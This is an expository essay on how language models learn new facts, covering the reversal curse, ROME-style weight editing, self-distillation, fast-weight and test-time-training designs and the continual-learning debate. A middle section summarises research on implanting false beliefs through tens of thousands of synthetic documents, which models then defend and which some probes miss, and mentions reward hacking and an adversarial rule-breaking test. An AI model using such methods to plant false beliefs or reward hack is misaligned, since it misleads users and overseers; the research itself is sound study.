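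The cause seems to be next-token prediction. Training on the sentence about Barrington makes the model more likely to produce the film's title after her name, but doesn't train it to produce her name after the title. Similarly, a model trained only on "Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C" might not produce "Zorvathine" when asked which metal melts when cooled.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the reversal curse persists in models trained on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare even in that much text. They also trained models on reversed text, keeping names intact, and this greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

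A fair test has to ask for something that follows from the original statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inverse. If Zorvathine is a metal, it doesn't follow that any given metal is Zorvathine. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses properly matched relations and attributes the failures to word order rather than to difficulty understanding inverse relations. Training on both orders largely removed the failures.

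But a model that answers in both directions may have learned two separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained a small Gemma model on sentences that were each preceded by a copy with some words blanked out. The model sometimes had to fill in the name from the description. It then correctly answered 45 percent of the reversed celebrity questions, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When the blanks never covered the name, its accuracy fell to zero. Inside the network, the researchers could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. They looked only for linear relationships, so the network could have linked a fact to its reverse in some more complicated way.

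### Editing a single fact

Some researchers have tried to write facts into a network directly, without training it on text. The best-known early method is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats part of a middle layer as a lookup table. When the model reads "France", this part receives a list of numbers, k, and multiplies it by a grid of weights, W, to produce an output that carries information about France. To make the model say that the capital of France is Rome, the researchers find an output v* that leads to "Rome" and change the grid so that k produces it. The simplest such change is

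W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new grid by k gives exactly v*, and any input at right angles to k gives the same output as before. ROME's full formula also adjusts for which inputs are common in ordinary text, so that the edit changes their outputs less. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can make thousands of edits, according to *MEMOIR* (2025).

These edits can be too precise. A ROME edit works in only one direction, so teaching a model the reverse of a fact takes a second edit. A new fact should also change the answers to related questions. For example, a model taught that the capital of France is Rome should also say that the river running through the French capital is the Tiber. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called such changes "ripple effects" and introduced a set of tests for them, which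 the leading editing methods often failed.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL, an old model, answered 61.5 percent of direct questions correctly but only 12.5 percent of questions that combined the new fact with another one.

The order in which a network uses its layers causes part of the problem. To answer the question about the river, the model has to connect France to Rome before it can connect Rome to the Tiber. If the edit is in a later layer than the information about Rome, the model reaches Rome too late to use that information. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a remedy that writes the fact into the network more than once. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of 15.5 percentage points, but the edited fact also began to displace other information.

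*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tests a newer method that adjusts a fact and related facts together. The method scored 9.4 percent higher than the best earlier one on questions with two to four steps, and its lead was greatest on those with the most steps. The result shows that a network can hold a consistent set of changes, but the researchers supplied the other changed facts for each question along with the edit, so the model didn't have to work them out.

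Some successes of editing may also be illusory. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that even the best methods often rely on shortcuts, which show up when a question contains a negation or asks the model to check a statement. For example, an edited model might have learned only to say "Rome" whenever someone mentions the capital of France.

The old answer usually survives as well. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), O'Neill and colleagues report that switching off fewer than 10 percent of the edited weights reversed more than 70 percent of ROME and MEMIT edits, including edits they had not used to choose those weights. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes how to recover many of the original answers by changing only the prompt. Educated adults also keep their old intuitions about which things are alive, but they can usually reason with the scientific idea too.

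### The same text in the prompt and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two ways of learning. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context window or through fine-tuning, using nonsense words so that it couldn't rely on pretraining. For instance, after learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, it had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

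Their largest test used a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The model might learn that gruds are abmes (dogs are mammals) and that abmes are rony (mammals are warm-blooded). It then had to work out that gruds are rony.

The model generally drew more of these inferences when the text was in its context window than after fine-tuning. It correctly answered nearly all the reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities with the text in context, and almost none after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always preferred other celebrities' names that it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence.

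The difference was smaller in the hierarchy, where fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts can also help a model reach the answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, both facts can help it associate eagles with birds. A model may therefore use a new fact more easily when its training text also covers the surrounding subject.

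Both methods did poorly when the model had learned only which larger group a category belonged to. The model was in a similar position to someone who hears one sentence about a new metal and has to infer everything else about it. Having the text in the model's context helped very little.

To improve fine-tuning, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the text and write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, some of which combined several documents, and then added these to the training data. This removed much of fine-tuning's disadvantage compared with putting the original text in context, and in several tests the fine-tuned model did better. The added sentences stated conclusions that the model would otherwise have had to draw when asked a question, though they contained no new information about the invented world. The researchers used only one model and mostly nonsense words, so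 the size of the improvement could be different for ordinary facts.

### Study material written by the model

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested whether a model could prepare its own lessons from a short announcement. They wrote 75 hypothetical news items and five questions about the consequences of each. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model has to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights answered such questions well when the news was in the prompt, but much worse after fine-tuning on the news alone.

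The researchers then had the models write paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers based on the news. For the questions and answers, a model wrote questions about the news, then answered them in a separate conversation with the news in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned each model on what it had written, without the news in the prompt. Questions and answers worked best. In mathematics and programming, larger models trained this way did almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt.

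Paraphrases did little for a model with 14 billion weights, although O'Neill and colleagues found that recall questions and restatements are enough. The tasks may explain the difference, since applying a definition to new numbers is harder than saying how to melt a metal. Rewording may be enough to make a simple fact usable, while a procedure needs worked examples.

When Park and colleagues put the news at the start of each training example, the models learned almost nothing from the questions and answers that followed. The news made the answers easy to predict, so the prediction error was small and training barely changed the weights. The same could happen when a model trains on a textbook that defines a term on one page and uses it on the next.

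The weakest models did not benefit even from good study material. Strong models learned less from material that weak models had written, though they could still end up better than those models. Letting a model teach itself is also risky. If it wrongly concludes that a warm Zorvathine pan would melt on the stove and includes this in its study material, fine-tuning could make the mistake permanent.

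### A model as its own teacher

Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another. In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are two versions of the same model, but only the teacher can see the explanation. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a procedure that would work like this for Zorvathine:

1. The student gets a question, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid, and writes an answer without seeing the explanation.
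2. The teacher gets the question and the explanation. At each point in the student's answer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. The training program compares these with the student's own probabilities and shifts the student's weights to bring the two closer.
4. The updated student writes an answer to another question, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student has written "You should" and the next word could be "heat" or "cool". The student gives "heat" a probability of 0.95 and "cool" 0.05. The teacher, having seen the explanation, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The training program can measure the difference with the KL divergence, as in the earlier research on forgetting:

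0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.95) ≈ 2.38

Self-distillation doesn't require anyone to write example answers for the student to copy. The student also trains on sentences it generates itself, which should limit forgetting for the reasons Shenfeld found in earlier work on reinforcement learning. Unlike reinforcement learning, self-distillation can teach the student a word it would almost never produce, because the teacher assigns a probability to every word.

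Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 that it had not seen in pretraining. Some questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Answers with every detail correct (%) | Indirect questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
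| Training on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

A model trained by self-distillation did nearly as well on the test as a model with the right article in its prompt, although it had no text to consult. In another experiment, a model trained this way learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, while ordinary fine-tuning on each new skill damaged the others.

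The method works only if the model can already learn well from its prompt. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion weights did better by four and seven points respectively. Self-distillation also took about four times as long and still caused some forgetting. Student models sometimes copied odd patterns from the teacher, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when they had been given no text.

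O'Neill and colleagues got less encouraging results with their twenty facts. After the last lesson, strict accuracy on earlier facts was 13 percent when the teacher had written the practice answers in advance, and 27 or 31 percent when the student wrote its own, depending on how the researchers measured the divergence. Ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples did better, at 46 percent.

Differences between the two experiments could account for this. O'Neill and colleagues used a smaller model and taught it facts that contradicted what it already knew, while the disasters in the other experiment were only new information. Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, wrote the varied examples for ordinary fine-tuning, but in distillation the small model had to work out the consequences itself. In both experiments, the student learned more from practising on its own answers than from answers the teacher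 had prepared.

Self-distillation can also make a model worse at reasoning. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried it on five models that reason at length before answering, with a teacher that saw worked solutions to mathematics problems. All five models then scored lower on competition problems, and the worst affected fell from 37.2 to 30.8 percent. A teacher that has seen the solution has little need to hesitate or try another approach, and the students learned to do less of both. They used words such as "wait" and "but" less often and were less likely to catch their own mistakes.

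The damage was milder when the teacher saw only the final answer. With one model, the damage disappeared when the researchers turned reasoning off for training and back on for the test. The task probably also matters, since Shenfeld and colleagues raised a reasoning model's score on medical questions from 31.2 to 43.7 percent.

Developers could use a similar method to move a model's notes into its weights. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a version for knowledge gained from experience and for standing instructions. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that, after such training, putting the original text back in the prompt can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Park and colleagues similarly noticed that, during fine-tuning, some models got worse at using the news in a prompt as they got better at answering from memory, though longer training often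 repaired this. Reminding such a model about Zorvathine might therefore make its answer worse.

### Thousands of documents about one claim

A developer with a strong model and plenty of computing power can generate far more text about a claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach models false facts. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then produced about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on a mix of these documents and ordinary web pages.

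One false fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To see how far this spread, the researchers had the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models often used the false facts in such tasks, whether the facts came from the documents or from a persuasive prompt. A recent editing method related to ROME did poorly.

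The documents had a clearer advantage over the prompt when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. Models that had learned the fact from a prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on documents usually defended it. Extra reasoning made little difference. One model's response mentioned that people commonly recommend 350 °F for cakes but still gave 450 °F as the answer.

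This is stronger evidence of displacement than any from single edits, but the displacement depended on how plausible the claim was. A model taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it. Zorvathine is probably an intermediate case, because it breaks a general rule about metals but no one has direct evidence about it.

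Slocum and colleagues also tested the networks with probes, simple programs trained to tell true statements from false ones by a network's internal activity. Standard probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. More demanding probes could still pick out most of the implanted facts, but not the most plausible ones.

Models typically began to accept a claim only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, whereas Kelemen and colleagues' ten-page picture book was enough for many children. Variety again mattered. With the number of documents fixed, models trained on paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on diverse documents, but were worse at working out the claim's consequences.

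Training a model on so many documents about something false can also affect how it judges other things. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that models trained this way on a single fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist. That would be a serious drawback when the aim is to teach a model about one odd metal, though the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning held up.

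Sutradhar and Roger wanted to avoid training a model for every new fact, so they trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt each time. They hoped it would learn to treat whatever appeared there as existing knowledge. They tested it on facts outside the training set and counted how often it acted on a fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rose from 9 percent for the original model to 86 percent after training on 10,000 facts. The model kept most of its ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, but it changed its answers after objections more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

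A model may also accept a claim without the further effects its developers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to keep a model that later learned to reward hack from misbehaving more generally, but they failed to do so.

Developers also can't rely on a model to discount a doubtful source during training. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, and this made almost no difference to how firmly the models held the claims. How clearly the documents stated the claims and how well they agreed with one another mattered much more. In a conversation, a model can ask how the user knows that Zorvathine melts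 in the cold. Training makes the model better at predicting the text whether or not it is true, so someone has to check the user's claim before training begins.

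## Models whose weights change while they run

After training an explanation into a model, a developer normally freezes the weights again before anyone uses the model. Researchers have also built models that keep changing some of their weights while they read and answer. If one of these models read that Zorvathine melts in the cold, its weights could change immediately, without a developer choosing the sentence as training data. But most of these models are small, and researchers have mainly tested them on predicting or searching long texts rather than on learning from explanations.

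### Storing a fact in fast weights

Since the 1980s, researchers have experimented with fast weights, a part of a network that changes quickly in response to whatever the network is processing. The other weights are slow and change only in ordinary training. When a token xₜ arrives, the fast weights W change according to the formula

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇L(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

L is the network's error on the new token, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size. This is ordinary gradient descent, except that it happens during use and the network sees each token only once.

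Suppose the fast weights are two numbers, w₁ and w₂, that serve as a memory. Given a key (k₁, k₂), the memory returns w₁k₁ + w₂k₂, which should match a stored value. A value of 1 means "melts when cooled" and −1 means "melts when heated". If L is half the squared error and η is 1, each update subtracts the error times the key from the weights.

The memory's weights start at (0, 0), and the key for Zorvathine is (1, 0). The memory returns 0 instead of 1, an error of −1, so the weights become (1, 0). After one exposure, the memory returns the right answer for Zorvathine.

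The next fact in the text is that iron melts when heated. Iron's key is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with Zorvathine's because both are metals. The memory returns 0.6 instead of −1, an error of 1.6. Subtracting 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves the weights at (0.04, −1.28). The memory now correctly returns −1 for iron but only 0.04 for Zorvathine, so the update has erased nearly all of the earlier lesson.

The weights (1, −2) would be right for both metals, and the memory would approach them if the two sentences kept alternating. But a text may mention Zorvathine only once, so the interference that causes catastrophic forgetting over months of training can happen within a paragraph. Attention avoids this by storing every token's key and value separately, but the memory it needs grows with the text, and the model has to search all the stored keys for each new token. Fast weights take up the same space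 however long the text is, which is a large part of their appeal.

### Three designs that learn as they read

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) trains part of an otherwise fairly ordinary language model on the text it is reading. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a separate memory network. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called Hope, whose parts change at different speeds. The table compares the three designs. Feedforward layers come after the attention layers and process each token separately.

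| Design | What changes | Signal | How often | What a new session keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test-time training | Feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network | Errors in predicting the next token | Every 1,000 tokens | Nothing |
| Titans | A small memory network | Errors in matching keys to values | Every token, calculated in batches | Nothing, once the memory is cleared |
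| Hope | Memory networks and a chain of feedforward blocks | Errors added up over stretches of text | At several different rates | Possibly the slower changes, if someone saves them |

**Test-time training** means training a model on the particular case it is given. An older version, dynamic evaluation, continues ordinary training on the text the model is reading. This tends to help only a little, because ordinary training produces weights that predict well without further updates, not weights that improve quickly. Tandon and colleagues choose the starting weights for how well the model predicts while it is updating. During training, the model updates itself as it reads a text, and the training program then works back through those updates to find starting weights that would have led to fewer errors. In an experiment, a small network with no attention barely improved with dynamic evaluation,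 but with the new method it predicted almost as well as a network with full attention.

The full design uses attention for the most recent 8,000 tokens and relies on the weight updates for anything earlier. Each block whose weights change also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

With 3 billion weights, the model predicted the text of books slightly better than an ordinary transformer that could attend to all 128,000 tokens, and it processed them 2.7 times as fast. A model with the same short attention span but no updates did clearly worse, so the updates carried useful information forward. But part of the lead over the ordinary transformer existed before the model had learned anything from the book. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights are better because they only have to suit the next stretch of text, not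 everything that might follow.

The model was very bad at recalling exact details. When the researchers hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the ordinary transformer found it 99 percent of the time and the updating model 6 percent. A model that could find the key only in the last 8,000 tokens would score about the same. The updating model would probably also lose a single sentence about Zorvathine early in a long document, unless the text kept returning to the metal.

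**Titans** uses a memory of keys and values, as in the example with the two metals, but the memory is a small neural network and has a more elaborate update:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇L(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M stands for the memory's weights, and θₜ is now the step size. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory's answer is far from the value it should return. The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ carries over some of the recent surprise, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising passage. αₜ is the fraction of the old memory that fades at each step. The model computes θₜ, ηₜ and αₜ from the text.

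A sentence about a metal that melts in the cold should produce a large update in such a memory. A false sentence about iron could produce one just as large, because the gradient measures how unexpected a value is, not whether the claim is true.

The researchers trained versions of Titans with 170 million to 760 million weights. When they hid a string in 16,000 tokens of text, the best version, which also used attention, found it 95 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the type of string. Mamba2, another design with a memory of fixed size, found it at most 5 percent of the time. A fine-tuned version of Titans also beat GPT-4 at answering questions about facts scattered through very long documents. Answering such questions is closer to using an explanation than finding a hidden string is, although the training had prepared the model for this kind of question.

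Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version of Titans for *Titans Revisited* because the original work came without code. The memory improved results over attention alone, both in filling in missing words and in recommending films. They then froze everything except the memory and trained it on news articles. After 50 passes, the scores for filling in missing words had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more training they slowly got worse. This version was much simpler than the original and usually read text in very short chunks, so the result may not apply to larger models. But it shows that a network can keep changing its weights without getting noticeably better at its task.

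*Titans* is subtitled "Learning to Memorize at Test Time", and "memorizing" is probably a better word than "learning" for what the model does. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related memory, avoids the term "test-time training" because skills and knowledge typically don't carry over once the memory is cleared.

Behrouz and colleagues designed **Hope** to make some of the changes last longer. They describe an ordinary transformer as having two extreme speeds, since attention adapts to every new token and the weights never change during use. Hope adds speeds in between. Text passes through a chain of feedforward blocks, some of which update after short stretches and others after long ones. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they stored, and the network can partly recover it from the slow blocks, which keep information longer. Hope also includes a version of the Titans memory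 that adjusts how it computes its keys, values and step sizes.

The researchers trained models with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights from scratch. At the larger size, Hope averaged 58.0 percent on a set of common-sense and language tests, compared with 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a transformer. The transformer was much better at precise recall. On a test of finding the right item among many labelled ones in 16,000 tokens of text, the transformer succeeded 61 percent of the time and Hope 15 percent.

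In other experiments, the researchers converted existing Llama 3 models by letting their feedforward layers update at different rates, kept the ordinary attention, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. One test came closer to teaching than any other test of these three designs. A model read material about two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated phrases in both into English. The Kalamang material comes from a benchmark built around a grammar book, so it probably contained some explanations.

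A model that relied on in-context learning alone could translate either language after studying only that one, but did much worse after studying both. With three extra levels of memory, the converted model translated almost as well after studying both languages as the ordinary model did after studying one. This is encouraging evidence that updates during use can preserve something taught. However, a translator can do fairly well with word lists and example sentences, without using any rule of grammar. The questions also came at the end of the same stream of text as the study material, so the test doesn't show whether the model could still translate any Kalamang in a new conversation.

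### A model that writes its own lessons

Some systems update more slowly, turning new material into training data before changing the weights. In earlier experiments, researchers prompted models to write study questions or rephrasings. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that also learns which study material works.

The model reads a passage and writes several versions of a "self-edit", in this case a list of the passage's implications. For each version, the researchers train a copy of the model on the list and ask it questions about the passage, which it can no longer see. They then train the original model to write more lists like the one that helped most. The copies serve only to test the lists. The original model learns to write better study material, a skill it can apply to new passages.

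On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, this raised accuracy from 33.5 to 47.0 percent when the model answered without access to the passages. The model's own lists worked better than lists from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Answering questions without the passages tests learning from text more directly than predicting the next page of a book does.

Most SQuAD questions can be answered with something the passage states, though, so they are a weak test of whether the model can work out further consequences. SEAL's training also depends on questions with known answers, which a user explaining an odd metal rarely supplies.

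Zweiger and colleagues also had a Llama model with 1 billion weights choose settings for its own training on puzzles made of coloured grids, such as the number of passes over the examples and whether to add rotated copies of them. After reinforcement learning, 72.5 percent of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20 percent before. In-context learning solved none of the puzzles. But the test had only 8 puzzles, and the researchers had selected ones that the model could solve with good settings.

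*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up with a model of 8 billion weights, points out that a self-edit could be any program that changes the system, including the software around the model, and not just a list of sentences. In practice, its self-edits are also limited to training data and settings.

### Changing a few slots in a large memory

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) limit which weights a new fact can change, whereas SEAL improves what the model trains on. They replaced one feedforward layer of a model with a memory of a million slots. The model reads only a few dozen slots for each token in each of four parallel searches, so different facts can use mostly different weights.

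Some slots are useful for almost any text, and changing those would do widespread damage. The researchers therefore give each slot a score:

score = (the slot's share of all reads in the new batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches in which the model read the slot. If it read the slot in all 1,000, the logarithm is zero, so the slot scores zero however heavily the model uses it for the new fact. If it read the slot in only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes the highest-scoring slots and nothing else in the model.

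The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time. They reworded each fact to fill a batch of 64 examples and changed at most 500 slots per step. Afterwards, the model's score on a separate set of general knowledge questions fell by 11 percent. It fell by 71 percent with LoRA and 89 percent with full fine-tuning, and neither method taught the model more of the new facts.

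The change lasts beyond the session, and this is one of the strongest results on learning facts in sequence without damaging other knowledge. But the model was tested on the new facts with the trivia questions themselves, so it didn't have to work out anything further. The facts were also ordinary and contradicted nothing the model had learned. Protecting the most widely used slots could, like EWC, make it harder to correct a mistaken general idea.

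Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes how to add such layers to already pretrained models, and also reports little forgetting compared with full fine-tuning.

### Dividing a lesson between prompts and weights

Another way to protect the weights is to store part of each lesson outside them. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Fast-Slow Training. Its "fast weights" are actually text prompts rather than model weights, so they are quick and easy to change.

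The method alternates between improving a model's prompts and training the model. Another model criticises the first model's attempts at a task and proposes better prompts. The system keeps four or eight prompts that work well on different problems. The first model is then trained with those prompts for six steps of reinforcement learning.

The table compares this with reinforcement learning alone, mostly on Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The final scores are estimates of where each learning curve would level off.

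| Task | Steps needed to match the best score of reinforcement learning alone | Final score, reinforcement learning alone (%) | Final score, Fast-Slow Training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a program will output | One-third as many | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| Mathematics | About 70 percent as many | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| Checking claims against several documents | One-third as many | 17.3 | 25.0 |

The weights also changed less. At the same score, the KL divergence between the trained model and the original was up to 70 percent lower than with reinforcement learning alone. This seems to have left the model better able to learn a new task. When a model trained on mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning was then trained to check claims, it scored about zero for nearly all of the next 400 steps. A model that had learned mathematics by Fast-Slow Training learned to check claims almost as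 well as one with no earlier training.

However, part of what the system learns stays in the prompts. When checking claims, the trained model scored 21.2 percent with its improved prompts and 11.6 percent with the original prompt. In mathematics, almost all of the improvement was in the weights.

The criticism that guides the prompts is a kind of explanation, and it helps most when a model has almost no successes to learn from. On an artificial task of finding a path between two points, the original model almost never succeeded. Reinforcement learning alone made no real progress for about 250 steps, because a score of zero doesn't show what to do differently. With written comments on where each path went wrong, the system began to improve after about 50 steps. But these comments explain how to do a task, and Tiwari and colleagues didn't test whether a model could learn a surprising fact this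 way and apply it elsewhere.

### Learning from live use

*CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service" (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), describes a prototype that trains a model on its conversations while it is still serving users. The system stores each conversation with a score for how well the model did. A separate processor trains a LoRA add-on on the stored conversations, then loads the new version into the running model. To users, it looks like any other chat service.

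The researchers tested it with Qwen3-8B on 100 scenarios in which the model had to follow a set of complicated rules. Another model played the users, trying to persuade Qwen3-8B to break the rules and changing tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. The scenarios came in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved a version of Qwen3-8B after each group.

| Method | Success on later groups it had not yet met (%) | Final success on all groups (%) | Average loss on earlier groups (percentage points) |
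|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Not measured | 27.2 | Not measured |
| Examples in the context window | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| Weight updates with PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| Weight updates with self-distillation | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

The score on later groups is the fairest measure of learning, because the final score includes scenarios that the model had already trained on. Even so, 61.2 percent is a large improvement from so few conversations. Self-distillation could use written feedback as well as a score, which may be why it did so much better than PPO. In-context learning didn't help this small model, but stronger models are much better at using their context, so the gap might be smaller for them.

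Reusing old conversations was important for learning from so few. With another form of reinforcement learning, results improved as the system kept each conversation for longer, up to 25 updates. At 50 updates, training became unstable because the model had changed too much since it produced the conversations.

CLaaS also needs a way to score conversations. In the experiment, an automatic checker had access to the rules and could detect whether the model had broken them. A conversation in which a user claims that Zorvathine melts in the cold would be much harder to score, because the user's satisfaction with the answer doesn't show that the claim is true. Every update also changes a model that the developer may already have tested for safety.

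A commercial product can update a model's weights from live use, at least for a narrow task. The company that makes Cursor, a programming tool, said in 2025 that it trained its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accepted or rejected, and released new versions several times a day. This is much faster than the weeks or months that Krishnamurthy gives for most providers, though each version is still frozen while people use it. The model also isn't learning from explanation, because rejecting a suggestion doesn't show what was wrong with it.

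## Whether deployed models should keep learning in their weights

Systems such as CLaaS show that a company can keep training a model while people use it. Arguments about whether companies should do this with general chatbots often mix up two questions: whether a model has to change its weights to learn as people do, and whether it is wise to change them after release. Someone could think that human-like learning requires weight updates and still not want a company to allow them in released models yet.

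### A world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, whose group developed continual backpropagation, has founded a company called Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because people used to take it for granted that all learning is continual.

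Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating. Suppose a laboratory works with Zorvathine every day. Its staff will learn hundreds of small things about the metal, such as how long a part lasts in an unheated van. No developer could put all this into a training set beforehand, and hardly anyone outside the laboratory needs it. A bigger model trained on more text would still lack this knowledge.

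This is a good argument for updating something, but not necessarily the weights. The staff could write their findings in a file for a frozen model to read. To rule this out, Sutton and Javed also need to argue that text can't hold enough of what an agent learns, which is more plausible for skills than for facts. The models Epoch AI tested didn't play a board game like experts after reading an expert's general advice, though newer models have since improved using their own notes.

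Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But the experiments that introduced the method tested whether networks could keep learning new tasks, not whether they remembered old ones.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, makes a more practical argument. Transformer reports that in June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and expected it to hold back general AI for years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, later agreed. An employee six months into a job is usually much more useful than a new one, mostly because of what they have learned from colleagues and their own mistakes. A frozen model has to get all this from written instructions. Patel compared this to trying to teach the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student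 notes on what went wrong, which would never teach anyone to play.

The saxophone is a well-chosen example because playing it depends on physical skill that is very hard to put into words. Much of what a new office employee learns, such as who approves invoices or which customer hates phone calls, is easier to write down. A model can also read a firm's entire correspondence about a customer before replying to a single email, which no new employee would do.

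Other critics agree with Patel that models don't learn as people do but doubt that it matters so much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models would transform the world even if they never got continual learning and stayed at about their level at the time.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what technical obstacle was most likely to prevent superintelligent AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which models excel at whatever people put into a benchmark but don't generalise beyond it, and nobody solves continual learning. Millidge thought this unlikely. John Schulman, of Thinking Machines, agreed with the description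 but put more weight on models' poor judgment and their difficulty checking their own work. A model that learned on the job would still have those weaknesses, at least at first.

Some people at Anthropic have been more optimistic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Anthropic still freezes its released models, so Douglas was right only if better notes count as a solution.

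### Long windows, notes and frequent retraining

People who expect frozen models to be good enough usually rely on combining several methods. A model uses an explanation immediately in its context window, saves it in notes for later, and gets widely useful knowledge from the next round of retraining. Each method makes up for a weakness in another. Hou and colleagues describe a general shift toward storing more of what systems learn outside the weights, where people can edit it.

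Retraining works best for knowledge that many people write about. It won't help the laboratory, however often the developer does it, because the laboratory's notes on Zorvathine are private. The laboratory depends on its files, which could eventually become too long for a model to read.

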